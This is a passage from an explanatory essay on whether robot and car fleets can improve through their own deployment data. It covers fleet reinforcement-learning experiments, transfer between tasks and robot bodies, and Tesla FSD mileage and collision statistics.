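|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| Recap | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| Reinforcement learning on stored data | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| The same, then four hours of fleet work | 99% | 91% | 95% |

Better use of stored data accounted for 12 of the 19 percentage points between the first and last rows, and the other seven came after the fleet started work. Gaining seven points in an afternoon is still impressive, because it removed more than half of the remaining shortfall. But people had recorded about four fifths of the stored data, so the result is little evidence of what a fleet could do without them.

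The average of 95% also mixes two kinds of score. For the grocery jobs, it is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the longer jobs, which have five to eight steps, judges gave each step a full point, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, or nothing. But a customer who orders a cocktail cares about whether the robot completes the whole job. If a robot succeeded at each step 91% of the time, independently of the others, and failed outright the rest of the time, it would finish all the steps in 47 to 62% of attempts. The half points make the true completion rate hard to infer.

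Part of the gain came from a change to the value function. The same situation can turn out well or badly, and averaging the outcomes can hide a movement that rarely occurs but works reliably. The researchers therefore had their model predict the spread of outcomes and trained towards the better end, more cautiously where the spread was wide. The score on the longer jobs was 91% with this method and 78% when the model predicted a single number.

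The system was also fast. In an eight-hour run, the median recording was available for training 41 seconds after the attempt ended, and the median new policy reached a robot in 38 seconds. Data transfer evidently doesn't explain why Ambi Robotics usually takes a month between upgraded models. The experimental system sent out new versions automatically, while a company with paying customers has good reason to test each one first.

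### Failures that find the right successes

Both Recap's box assembly and the 16-robot fleet relied on people ready to take control. In October 2026, a team from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI tried to remove that need. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes their approach, Collective Experience Learning, and their tests of it on five tasks with up to 96 robots.

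People still prepared the starting policy for each task. They recorded demonstrations, then watched a fleet at work and corrected it. After that, the robots trained only on actions they had carried out themselves. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. When an attempt failed, the system did the following:

1. It took up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt did. The gap leaves out movements from after the robot had already failed.
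2. It compared the camera images and joint positions in this clip with recent successful attempts from the whole fleet, and found the best-matching stretch in each. The match could run at a different speed, taking up to about twice as long as the failed clip.
3. It kept the ten closest matches and added a second of recording before and after each one.
4. It made training draw on these stretches more often. The extra weight faded as new failures came in, losing half its effect after five or six more searches.

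The policy practises only successful actions, and failures determine which ones. For instance, when one robot failed to insert the second flower into a vase, the search found clips of robots succeeding at that step. When a gripper missed the corner of a T-shirt, the search found clips of the same step performed on shirts of other colours.

The researchers use a simplified model to explain why this should help. A task has several stages, and the robot must get through all of them, so its chance of success is

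J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)(1 − φ₃)…

where φ is the failure rate of each stage. In this model, one more successful example of stage k raises J by an amount proportional to J × φₖ². One factor of φ appears because a policy that almost always gets a stage right learns little from seeing it done again. The other appears because improving an unreliable stage does more for the whole task. An example of a stage that fails 10% of the time is therefore worth 100 times as much as an example of one that fails 1% of the time.

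The formula also implies diminishing returns. When a stage's failure rate halves, each further example helps only a quarter as much, and the next halving takes about twice as many examples as the last. Choosing the right examples makes learning faster but doesn't remove this slowdown.

### From 36% to 97%

The researchers tested each policy in 120 unassisted attempts on two robots that had contributed no training data. They also had six people do the same tasks by teleoperation.

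| Task | After demonstrations | After human corrections | After learning from the fleet's own actions | Robots in the last stage | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 83.3% |
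| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 75.0% |
| Mean | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | | 80.7% |

Human corrections raised the mean success rate the most, by almost 45 percentage points. The fleet's own actions added another 16. This last stage looks more important when measured by failures, because it cut the average failure rate from 19% to 2.7%.

The final policies also did better than the average operator, probably because they copied only attempts that had worked. But the operators varied a lot. On phone packing, one succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two succeeded in 19, so the fleet's 98.3% was far above the average operator but only slightly above the best.

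Packing a phone was the most demanding test. The robot puts a manual, a cable, a charger, a phone case and the phone into a box and closes the lid, which takes two to three minutes. The 96 robots worked for a little under seven hours in one day and made 9,834 attempts. The resulting policy failed in two of its 120 test attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its success rate of about 94% to 99.5%. That interval includes 97%, the low end of Paxton's estimate of what most customers require, so the test can't show that the robot is good enough.

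### Small fleets that made the policy worse

For phone packing, the researchers repeated the last stage with fleets of six sizes. Every robot had the same time to collect data, and each run began with the policy that succeeded 79.2% of the time.

| Robots | Success rate | Change from the start, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | −28.3 |
| 8 | 70.8% | −8.3 |
| 16 | 86.7% | +7.5 |
| 32 | 92.5% | +13.3 |
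| 64 | 95.0% | +15.8 |
| 96 | 98.3% | +19.2 |

With eight robots, the policy's success rate at assembling stools also fell, from 81.7% to 75%. The smallest fleet ended below its starting point on all five tasks, although the differences for flowers and T-shirts could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes may be too few and too similar to cover the situations in which it fails. The training also left out the earlier demonstrations and corrections, so a policy with little new data may have lost some of what it had learned from people.

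A company with eight robots could therefore try this loop for a day, find its policy worse than before, and keep the old version, so the loop would not start. Levine's test for starting the loop is whether a robot is useful enough for real work, but here the fleet also had to be large enough, or perhaps had to collect data for longer.

The experiment doesn't show whether 16 robots could match 96 by working six times as long. They could if only robot-hours matter, but not if variety between robots matters too, and there are signs that it does. Robots of the same model differ slightly in their hardware and calibration, and in the 96-robot run some succeeded in most of their attempts while others mostly failed. Since the tests used unfamiliar robots, a policy trained on more machines had an advantage beyond the extra hours.

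The trend is encouraging for supporters of the loop. Failures fell about 30-fold with 24 times as many robots, which would put the scaling exponent near 1, or about 0.8 without the 96-robot run. Either exponent is well above the 0.5 for new places and objects. But the figures come from one task at one site, and the 96-robot result is based on two failures.

The results also depended heavily on details of the method. With 16 robots, the researchers changed one setting at a time:

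| Method with 16 robots | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% |
| Extra weight fades more slowly | 82.5% |
| New policy sent to robots a third as often | 80.0% |
| Starting policy | 79.2% |
| New policy sent to robots five times as often | 75.0% |
| Extra weight fades faster | 70.8% |
| No use of failures to find successes | 64.2% |
| No extra second before and after each match | 57.5% |

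Four of the six changes left the policy worse than at the start. The obvious approach, training the policy equally on all of its own successes, lowered performance by 15 percentage points. Working robots produced data the policy could learn from, but somebody had to find settings under which it did. If every new task needs a similar search, engineers' time will limit how fast the loop can spread, unless AI systems take over the search too.

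### Why more corrections stopped helping

With human corrections, performance rose at first and then stalled as the researchers added more robots to the correction stage. On phone charging, the success rate was 59.2% with both four and eight robots. On phone packing, doubling the fleet from eight to 16 raised it only from 65.0% to 67.5%. On stool assembly, it was 80% with both four and eight robots, then fell to 63.3% with 16.

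At the other extreme, corrections on a single robot cut the policy's success rate at assembling stools from 63.3% to 1.7%. The policy may have adapted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits. For the larger fleets, the researchers suspect that people could not watch and correct so many robots well, though the data also changed in other ways. If they are right, expanding a loop that relies on corrections takes more operators as well as more robots, and those operators need to correct in similar ways.

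Still, a little well-placed human correction can apparently replace a lot of unassisted robot work. The researchers also tried RLT, which leaves the main policy unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the robot's movements. One robot practised phone packing for about 40 attempts, with people controlling it for roughly 40% of the recording, and its success rate rose from 79.2% to 85%. The 16 robots that learned without corrections reached 86.7%, which would have taken them about 1,600 attempts at the pace of the 96-robot run. RLT had mixed results on other tasks, and ended slightly below the starting policy on flowers and stools.

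The researchers' comparison with Recap is less informative. Recap reached only 75% on phone packing, but the researchers ran it for a single round, with 458 new recordings and 978 from the correction stage. The 96 robots had nearly 10,000 new attempts to learn from, so the gap may be due more to the amount of data than to the method.

### The work that people still do

During the 96-robot run, nobody gave the robots demonstrations or corrections, but operators still had to judge each attempt, reset the scene, watch for danger and repair hardware. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, so operators had to judge an attempt and reset a scene every two and a half seconds on average.

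Other projects have automated parts of this work:

| Work | Replacement tried elsewhere | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | Generalist's GEN-1.5 learns simple tasks from one demonstration | It succeeded only 59% of the time |
| Judging attempts | A model that predicts the steps left, or an existing record such as a library catalogue | The model's errors, and jobs with no such record |
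| Resetting the scene | Nvidia's ENPIRE has the robot undo its own work | Jobs that a robot can't undo |
| Watching for danger | Force sensors call a person when contact forces are unexpected | The person, and dangers without contact |
| Repairs | Software restarts a failed control program | Broken hardware |

*Learning from Fleet Experience* cites work by Ghasemipour and colleagues on the second of these jobs. They train a model to predict how many steps remain until success, then use its predictions both to reward the robot and to recognize when it has finished, so a fleet can practise with limited supervision. According to Amin and colleagues, such earlier studies used tasks like moving a bowl or pushing objects on a table. It is easier to tell from a camera whether these tasks have succeeded than whether a screw is tight.

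Resets may be less of a problem in paid work than in experiments. A packing robot doesn't need anyone to unpack its last order, because the next order arrives by itself. But a failed attempt can leave a spill or a jammed box that someone has to clear. A robot can also undo its work in some jobs but not in others, such as juicing oranges.

The software for the 96-robot run handled many faults without stopping the fleet. Thirty faults affected 22 of the robots and took up 1.3% of the robots' working time. Nineteen of the faults began with a computer or network problem. The researchers replayed the day's records to see how other designs would have done. If every fault had stopped all the robots for five minutes, the fleet would have completed 86% as many attempts as it did. If each update had waited for every robot to finish an attempt, it would have completed only a third as many as it did.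 Without such software, larger fleets would lose an increasing share of their time, because there would be more faults and each would stop more robots.

Demonstrations increase with the number of tasks, judging and resets with the number of attempts, and repairs with the number of robots. Collective Experience Learning removes corrections, but a fleet ten times as large would still need about ten times as many judgments and resets. Until something other than people does that work, the loop can't grow faster than the staff who do it.

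### A library that checks the answers

Scanford, a library robot built by Grannen and colleagues, shows how a workplace can supply training labels. It worked in Stanford's East Asia Library for ten days, four hours a day. The system kept a photograph only if the titles and call numbers its model read were close enough to those in the catalogue and the books stood in the expected order. It kept 5,019 of 8,232 photographs, and nobody had to label any of them for training.

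The catalogue makes this possible by giving the model a list of the books that should be on the shelf, which librarians had compiled long before the robot arrived. Without that check, a model trained on its own answers would learn its own mistakes. However, the filter tends to discard the photographs that the model read worst, which are probably the ones it could have learned most from. That might help explain why accuracy levelled off so early, at around 72%, though the researchers don't test this.

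Scanford is also a rare case in which the robot did useful work while it gathered data. It scanned 2,103 shelves, a job that librarians estimated would have taken them 18.7 hours. The robot took about 40 hours and needed 26 interventions, each shorter than five minutes. Twelve of these came on one day, when it reached some unusually short shelves that may have confused its navigation. The loop did not improve the navigation, because it trained only the model that identified the books.

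In the 96-robot run, by contrast, the robots worked at a single data-collection site, where operators reset the scene after each attempt and no customer paid for the work. Most of these experiments show only how useful the data is once someone has paid for the robots' time.

### From one good round to many

All of these experiments made robots more reliable or faster at tasks that researchers had chosen in advance. This matters because unreliability keeps many robots out of paid work. But Levine's loop also requires that better robots be used for new work and learn from it.

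None of the experiments included these steps. The 96-robot fleet was that size because researchers chose it, not because a better policy had attracted customers. The robots' jobs did not change either. Collective Experience Learning trained a separate policy for each of its five tasks, so success at packing phones could not improve the policy for stools. The 16-robot fleet shared one policy, but researchers tested that policy on the same eight jobs the robots had practised.

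The number of rounds is also small. Amin and colleagues measured two rounds of Recap. The other fleets updated their policies many times during a run, but each run lasted only hours. The drop in box assembly after the first round of Recap shows how little one round can reveal. Two rounds are enough to show that improvement can continue, but too few to show whether it is speeding up.

A second day of phone packing would also be less informative than the first. At the starting success rate of 79.2%, 9,834 attempts would include about 2,000 failures, compared with about 160 at 98.3%. The method uses failures to decide what to practise, so it would have about a twelfth as much guidance. Successful recordings would remain plentiful, but by the researchers' formula, each would help much less.

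To keep learning quickly, the fleet would have to move on to something harder. To test directly whether the loop is speeding up, researchers could give a fleet a series of new jobs, keep the number of staff constant, and record how many robot-hours and human hours each job takes to reach a success rate of, say, 98%. If later jobs were no easier than earlier ones but took fewer hours, the loop would be speeding up.

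## Whether learning some tasks improves others

Suppose a fleet of fixed size can do n jobs, has H hours a year for practice, and needs c hours of practice for each new job, so it adds H/c jobs a year. If practice improves only the task practised, every job starts from the same low skill, so c stays constant and the fleet adds jobs at a steady pace. If c falls in proportion to 1/n, the number of jobs grows exponentially, and if c falls faster than that, growth becomes runaway. A fleet that also gains robots as it learns more jobs could reach exponential or runaway growth with less transfer between tasks.

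Starting again on each new task can take little robot time. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve pretrained policies on individual tasks. After an average of 19 minutes of practice, the robots succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts at every task. Thirty attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of 99.9% from one of 97%. But if practice takes only minutes, a robot could practise about 25 such tasks in a shift, and preparing the tasks would probably take longer than practising them.

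A robot can start a new job with skill gained from pretraining on data that developers gathered, or from its own practice on earlier jobs. Both lower c, but only transfer from practice lets the loop strengthen itself.

### Practising up to 144 tasks at once

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella et al., 2026) directly tested whether practicing some tasks improves others. The researchers had π0.5 pick up household objects in simulated homes. Each task was one object in one scene, and the training sets ranged from a single task to 144 tasks (12 objects in 12 scenes each). The starting policy succeeded about 30% of the time on every set. In each of ten rounds, the robot tried every task 20 times and then learned from the results. The researchers tested it on familiar objects in new scenes and on six objects that were not in any training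 set, including a fork, a knife and a wine bottle.

They compared three ways of learning. The simplest trains the policy to copy its own successful attempts. The other two use a critic, a model that scores a possible movement by how soon it should lead to success. In one, the policy never changes; it generates 32 movements, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. In the other, training makes the policy more likely to produce movements the critic scores highly.

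Like Recap's value function, the critic counts steps, but it can also compare movements the robot hasn't made yet. It learns from its own later predictions. Suppose it scores a movement at −40, and five steps later it scores the robot's situation at −30. Counting those five steps, the movement was worth about −35, so training raises the movement's score.

Practising a single task made the robot worse at picking up unseen objects and brought at most modest gains when the same object appeared in a new scene. With more varied practice, both methods that used a critic began to improve performance on unseen objects too. The largest gains were 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 on unseen objects, which would put the success rates near 88% and 68%. Training the robot to copy successful attempts produced gains that transferred much less to new scenes and objects.

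Some of this gain may come from the amount of practice. The robot had 200 attempts to learn from with one task, while the critic methods had 43,200 with 144 tasks, in runs the researchers extended to 15 rounds. A smaller comparison kept the number of tasks at eight. Practising with eight objects in one scene each led to scores 9.4 points higher on unseen objects, but 6.6 points lower in unseen scenes, than practising with one object in eight scenes. Only practice with more objects eventually raised performance above the starting policy on both tests. This may be because a new object can need a different grasp, while a new kitchen mostly looks different.

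### Transfer between similar objects

Even with varied practice, the robot improved mainly on objects that resembled those it had practised with. It became better at picking up forks and knives once the training set included spatulas. Between 64 and 144 tasks this improvement levelled off, probably because the new objects (mugs, fruit and vegetables, salt and pepper shakers, and soap dispensers) are not much like cutlery. Shakers and dispensers are shaped more like bottles, and performance on two bottle-like objects rose at that point:

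| Unseen object | How the robot learned | Success after 64 tasks | Success after 144 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomizer | Critic chooses the movement | 29% | 42% |
| Atomizer | Policy trained towards the critic | 42% | 58% |
| Wine bottle | Critic chooses the movement | 24% | 44% |
| Wine bottle | Policy trained towards the critic | 9% | 12% |

Training the policy towards the critic gave the best results overall, but the robot became far worse at picking up wine bottles than it had been before practice. A company that looked only at the average would miss this decline.

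Picking things up is also a narrow family of tasks. Korniak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose tasks vary much more in layout, movement and goal. Practising as many as 64 of these tasks did not improve the robot's performance on 25 others. Copying successes made it considerably worse at those 25, while choosing movements with a critic did little harm. The researchers did not try the third method on LIBERO. All the experiments took place in simulation, and the researchers chose tasks at which the starting policy already had some success.

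A success rate of 68% is too low for most customers, so a robot would still have to practise with each new object. Earlier practice might make this faster. To test that, Korniak and colleagues gave a robot a critic trained on 64 tasks and had the robot practise new ones. It started well ahead of a robot with an untrained critic, but that robot caught up within one round and then did better. In this test, earlier practice gave a head start of about one round, so c would barely fall. However, the policy stayed fixed, and a policy that had improved through practice might carry over more.

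Practising tasks together did save computation. Sixteen separate runs needed 2.9 times as many training steps as one run on all 16 tasks to reach a similar improvement with the same amount of data.

### How new training erases old skills

A fleet usually meets its jobs one after another, which makes forgetting more likely. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured this on real robot arms. They trained π0.5 on five one-armed tasks in sequence, then repeated the experiment with five two-armed tasks. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit:

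| Training | One-armed tasks | Two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One after another, with old recordings mixed in | 97.2 | 97.2 |

When training included no recordings from earlier tasks, the policy's score on the second one-armed task fell to zero by the end. Mixing them in prevented this loss, even when only 2% of them were kept. How often training used them also mattered, since the policy still forgot a lot when only 5% of training batches came from old tasks.

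Earlier tasks also helped with later ones. With old recordings mixed into the training, new tasks scored about 10 points higher on average than with a separate policy. In the one-armed sequence, most of this gain seems to come from a single task, which scored 52 on its own and 96 at the end of the sequence. The gain was more evenly spread in the two-armed sequence. These results show that training on some tasks can improve performance on others. They don't show that a robot's own practice has the same effect, because all the training used human demonstrations.

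*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from simulated tasks. Zhu and colleagues object that the tasks in such benchmarks are very similar and may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. Either way, forgetting looks manageable, because a fleet's owner can keep old recordings. Retraining the model fully in each round, as Recap does, also avoids forgetting but becomes more expensive as the data grows.

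Training on several tasks together can also worsen performance on some of them. In a simulated comparison from *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026), joint training on ten tasks raised the average success rate from 35% to 54%, but success at moving a can to a pot fell by 31 percentage points. Another training method in the same study improved performance on every task, so such losses are avoidable.

### Passing practice on to a shared model

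*RoboCat* (2023) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to build a data loop across tasks. Researchers adapted a general policy to a new task with human demonstrations, used the adapted policy to generate more data, and retrained the general policy on the demonstrations and the generated data. On all four tasks they compared, this worked better than adding only the demonstrations. When they did this for many tasks, the new general policy usually matched or beat the adapted policies that had generated the data, and adapted better to a broader set of tasks. People still had to demonstrate each new task.

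π0.7, from Physical Intelligence, is a much more capable general policy. Its training data included runs by earlier policies, among them the ones that Recap had trained to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, found that one model could match all of these specialists, and could fold mixed laundry and build boxes faster. A version trained without the earlier runs did worse on every one of these tasks. Robots' own experience can therefore pass into a shared model, as the loop requires. But the comparison covered jobs that the earlier robots had already done, so it doesn't show that practice at making espresso helps with anything else.

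π0.7 can also do some things that nobody deliberately trained it to do, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping headphones with a cloth. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot. Some of the "new" tasks may be less new than they seem, because the dataset is so large that similar movements could be in it under other labels.

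Much of this ability seems to come from variety in the data. The company trained one version without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data, but the version without the most varied fifth did much worse on new tasks. This agrees with the simulated picking experiment and suggests that a fleet's recordings help most with new jobs when they add kinds of work missing from the dataset.

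Training also used labels for each recording's speed, its quality on a scale of one to five, and any mistakes. Adding worse recordings of laundry folding still improved the policy with these labels, but could make it worse without the labels. People scored the quality and marked the mistakes, so using more of a fleet's data this way takes more human work.

Teaching a robot a new job can become easier, though. π0.7 failed when it was simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. A person then talked it through the steps, and the company used the spoken instructions to train a second model to give such instructions automatically. Across five new tasks, the robot then did about as well without a coach as with one, and nobody had to control its arms to teach it. This supports Levine's expectation that better models can learn from simpler kinds of teaching.

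Practising the new task itself is still the more direct way to improve. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) had robots practise pushing blocks around a table while one person watched several of them. Their success rate rose from about 62% to 87%. The researchers then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which tends to spin when pushed. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the robots had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

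The 63% came from pretraining, demonstrations and block practice combined, and another 22 points came from practising with the banana. Pretraining also helped the practice, because the robots used a pretrained model to judge their own progress. In simulation, this model needed far fewer demonstrations when it was pretrained on images and text together than when its vision and language parts were pretrained separately. A better base model could therefore reduce c for every job, even if learning one job didn't help with the others.

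### From one robot to another

A company with several kinds of robot, or a model supplier with many customers, also needs skills to transfer between machines. Gao and colleagues describe results from Open X-Embodiment, a dataset that pools recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. Training on the pooled data helped on four of five robot setups that had little data of their own. On robots that already had plenty of data, the pooled model did not beat a model specialized for that robot. Sharing data may therefore help most with new robots that have little data.

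How the data is arranged can matter more than how many types of robot it covers. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) reports that, in simulation, adding more types of arm and gripper raised success on a new one only from 42% to 44%. Matched demonstrations, in which two robots do the same task with the same objects, helped much more. On real robots, adding them to a large mixed collection raised success rates by an average of 22.5%. Working fleets rarely produce such pairs by accident, although a warehouse that used two models of robot to fill the same orders might.

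Training on more varied bodies did improve the simulated walking policy, but that policy trained on far more bodies than any collection of real robot arms provides. Walking also doesn't require a robot to adapt its grip to an object.

Small technical choices can also decide whether a skill transfers. *SPACE* (2026) describes a test in which one type of arm was trained on a cloth task entirely from another type's recordings. The new arm did not reach far enough and never succeeded when the policy learned the commands sent to the original arm, but it succeeded 92% of the time when the policy learned how the original arm's hand had actually moved. *PointPilot* (2026) instead predicts how the object should move and then works out the arm's movements from that. On an unfamiliar simulated arm, its success rate fell by 17 percentage points, compared with 65 for an existing model.

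π0.7 provides a striking example on real hardware. It folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry recordings came from other robots, mostly small, light ones. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with these arms for the first time succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas operators of the small arms had often tilted the gripper.

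Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) explains why this could help start a loop. Customers won't buy a new kind of robot until it is useful, but making it useful has required data from that kind of robot. The company says its model can run unfamiliar two-armed robots immediately, which would let those robots start working and recording data. The initial skill would still come from pretraining, and the loop would continue only if the robots' recordings improved the shared model.

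### Fleets with one job and fleets with many

A fleet that does one job can become very reliable at it without being better prepared for the next one. If its owner trains a general policy further on that job alone, the policy may lose other skills. Keeping a separate policy for each job, as with the phone-packing fleet, prevents this loss but also stops training on one job from improving another. Mixing the new recordings into a larger dataset is safer than training on them alone, though even a large number of recordings of the same movement will add little.

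The number of jobs a robot does is only a rough guide to how varied its experience is. A robot that packs thousands of different products may practise more kinds of grasp than one that does three jobs with identical boxes. A laundry robot may work in many homes but handles mostly cloth, so the picking results suggest that its skill would transfer more readily to laundry in another home than to doing dishes.

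If a company has many jobs to choose from, the best next one is probably similar enough to earlier work that the robots start well, but different enough to require some new movements. As the fleet learned more jobs, more of the remaining ones would resemble something it already knew, and c could fall for a while. Eventually only unusual jobs would be left, and c would rise again. The fleet might add jobs faster and faster within a family such as picking and packing, then slow down when it reached work that required new skills, such as sewing or wiring.

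## What driving and warehouse fleets show

The deployment data loop has been running in cars for years, while most of the robot arms discussed so far have worked for months or, in experiments, hours. Driving is also a single job with an almost endless supply of new situations, so the loop can work there without much transfer between tasks. If fleet data can produce runaway growth, driving is a good place to look for early signs. As Levine noted, though, driving mistakes do more harm than most household ones, so a policy has to be very reliable before it can drive unsupervised.

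### How a car's recordings reach the model

Tesla sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, FSD relies on eight cameras and a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. Robotics companies have to pay operators for demonstrations and corrections, but Tesla owners can supply both by driving and by taking over when FSD errs. In the United States, they pay $99 a month for the system.

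Tesla can't upload all the video from eight cameras over billions of miles, so it has to choose which parts to collect. One of its tools is a "trigger", a set of conditions that each car checks for itself. For a study of lane changes in autumn 2025, Tesla sent a trigger to every car that had its newer computer and had FSD switched on in the settings. The trigger picked out moments when the turn signal was on and the car crossed a lane line. In about seven weeks it found 377 million lane changes under FSD and 500 million by human drivers.

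Tesla used this trigger to gather safety statistics, but a similar one could collect training clips of events such as drivers taking over near roadworks. The study shows how much a large fleet can help with Paxton's problem of rare failures. About one FSD lane change in nine million involved a minor collision, yet the fleet still recorded 42 such collisions. A hundred packing robots, each making one attempt a minute, would need about 190 working days to encounter a fault that rare once.

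Fleet data also feeds the route planner. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) describes a navigation model that learns from the routes Tesla's drivers prefer. Tesla sent FSD v15 to a first group of customers in November and planned a wide release for December.

### Eighteen billion supervised miles

By late November 2026, owners had driven 18.0 billion miles with FSD, about 7.2 billion of them in cities, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* (2026). Combined with yearly figures from Teslarati (2026), this gives a rough history of the fleet's data:

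| Year | Miles with FSD | Total by the end | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 million | 6 million | |
| 2022 | 80 million | 86 million | 14-fold |
| 2023 | 670 million | 756 million | 8.8-fold |
| 2024 | 2.25 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.0-fold |
| 2025 | 4.25 billion | 7.3 billion | 2.4-fold |
| 2026, to late November | 10.7 billion | 18.0 billion | 2.5-fold |

Runaway growth would require the percentage in the last column to keep rising. It fell every year until 2025, as it does for most products that start from almost nothing, and then rose slightly in 2026. Most of that rise came early in the year. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that owners drove 14 million FSD miles a day in January and 29 million by late April. Daily mileage doubled in those four months, then grew by less than half over the next seven, to about 40 million in November.

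Better driving may explain part of the burst, but Tesla also replaced outright sales of FSD in the United States with a subscription in February, and it now offers the system in around 20 markets.

There is better evidence that an improved policy took the cars to new kinds of places. The share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 32% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, and Tesla attributes the change to version 13 of the software, released at the end of 2024. Miles driven by hand showed no such shift. The fleet experiments left out this step in Levine's argument. However, Tesla doesn't say how many of the extra miles came from the new software and how many from having more cars on the road.

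### Fewer collisions in towns, but not on highways

The best measure of Tesla's progress is probably major collisions per mile on the same type of road. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. Tesla compared January to October of 2024 with the same months of 2025, using North American cars with the newer computer. The Dutch vehicle authority helped check the data.

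| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, 2024 | 2025 | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.10 | 0.12 | +17% | No |
| Main through roads | 0.24 | 0.14 | −40% | No |
| Busy streets in towns | 0.67 | 0.38 | −43% | Yes |
| Local streets | 1.04 | 0.60 | −43% | Nearly |

The result for busy streets gives a rough estimate of the scaling exponent. By mid-2025, total supervised miles were about 2.7 times the figure a year earlier, and the collision rate had fallen by a factor of 1.75. If fleet data caused the whole improvement, the exponent would be about 0.56, close to the 0.5 for Lin and colleagues' robots in new places. Statistical uncertainty in the collision rates alone means the exponent could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.87. The same calculation gives no useful exponent for highways, because collisions there did not become rarer.

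These rates measure the software and the driver together. A collision under FSD usually means that the software made a mistake or failed to avoid someone else's, and that the driver didn't prevent the crash. The rate could therefore fall because drivers became better at supervising, or rise because they trusted the system too much. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla can't adjust its fleet statistics for weather, traffic density or time of day. It describes the results as associations rather than proof of cause.

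Progress since then may have been slower. Tesla counted 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles over the twelve months to autumn 2026, or one every 6.0 million miles, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. The 2025 data give one every 5.0 million, so the rate fell by about a sixth. The comparison is loose because the newer figure may include cars with older computers and a different mix of roads. Teslas driven by hand, with automatic emergency braking and similar features, averaged 2.0 million miles between major collisions.

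Volunteers also log each time they have to take over to avoid danger. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 their tracker showed one such "critical disengagement" about every 340 miles. Roth reports in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* that this distance appeared to grow 20-fold with version 14.1, then dropped nearly to its old level with version 14.2 and stayed low. Tesla's stock of recordings grew during those months, so a shortage of data can't explain the drop, but a change in the software or in who reported their drives could.

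### Teslas with nobody supervising in the car

Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and human supervisors on board. A crowdsourced count now puts the fleet at more than 1,300, according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. ITHome's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists seven cities where passengers could ride with no supervisor in the car by November 2, 2026: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Some of these cars are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

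*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the fleet had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July and over a million by September 3. Tesla's counter passed six million on November 24, so the total had doubled about once a month since July. On December 2 the company announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this number may include supervised driving.

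The service is still limited. In October the cars kept mostly to low-speed routes within parts of each city and avoided most highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, state rules require a safety driver. The early safety record was also poor. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles up to January 2026, with monitors aboard. That estimate is based on about 14 crashes. It can't be compared with Tesla's figure of one major collision every six million miles, because the two count different kinds of collision.

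In early 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that safe unsupervised driving would need about ten billion miles of data. The fleet passed that total in the spring, but owners still had to supervise their cars when it reached 18 billion. In October, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, expected the first customers' cars to join the robotaxi network around the second quarter of 2027, and only in zones where the service already runs. The robotaxis show that Musk was not entirely wrong, but mileage was a poor guide to when the cars would be ready.

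### Waymo's driverless miles

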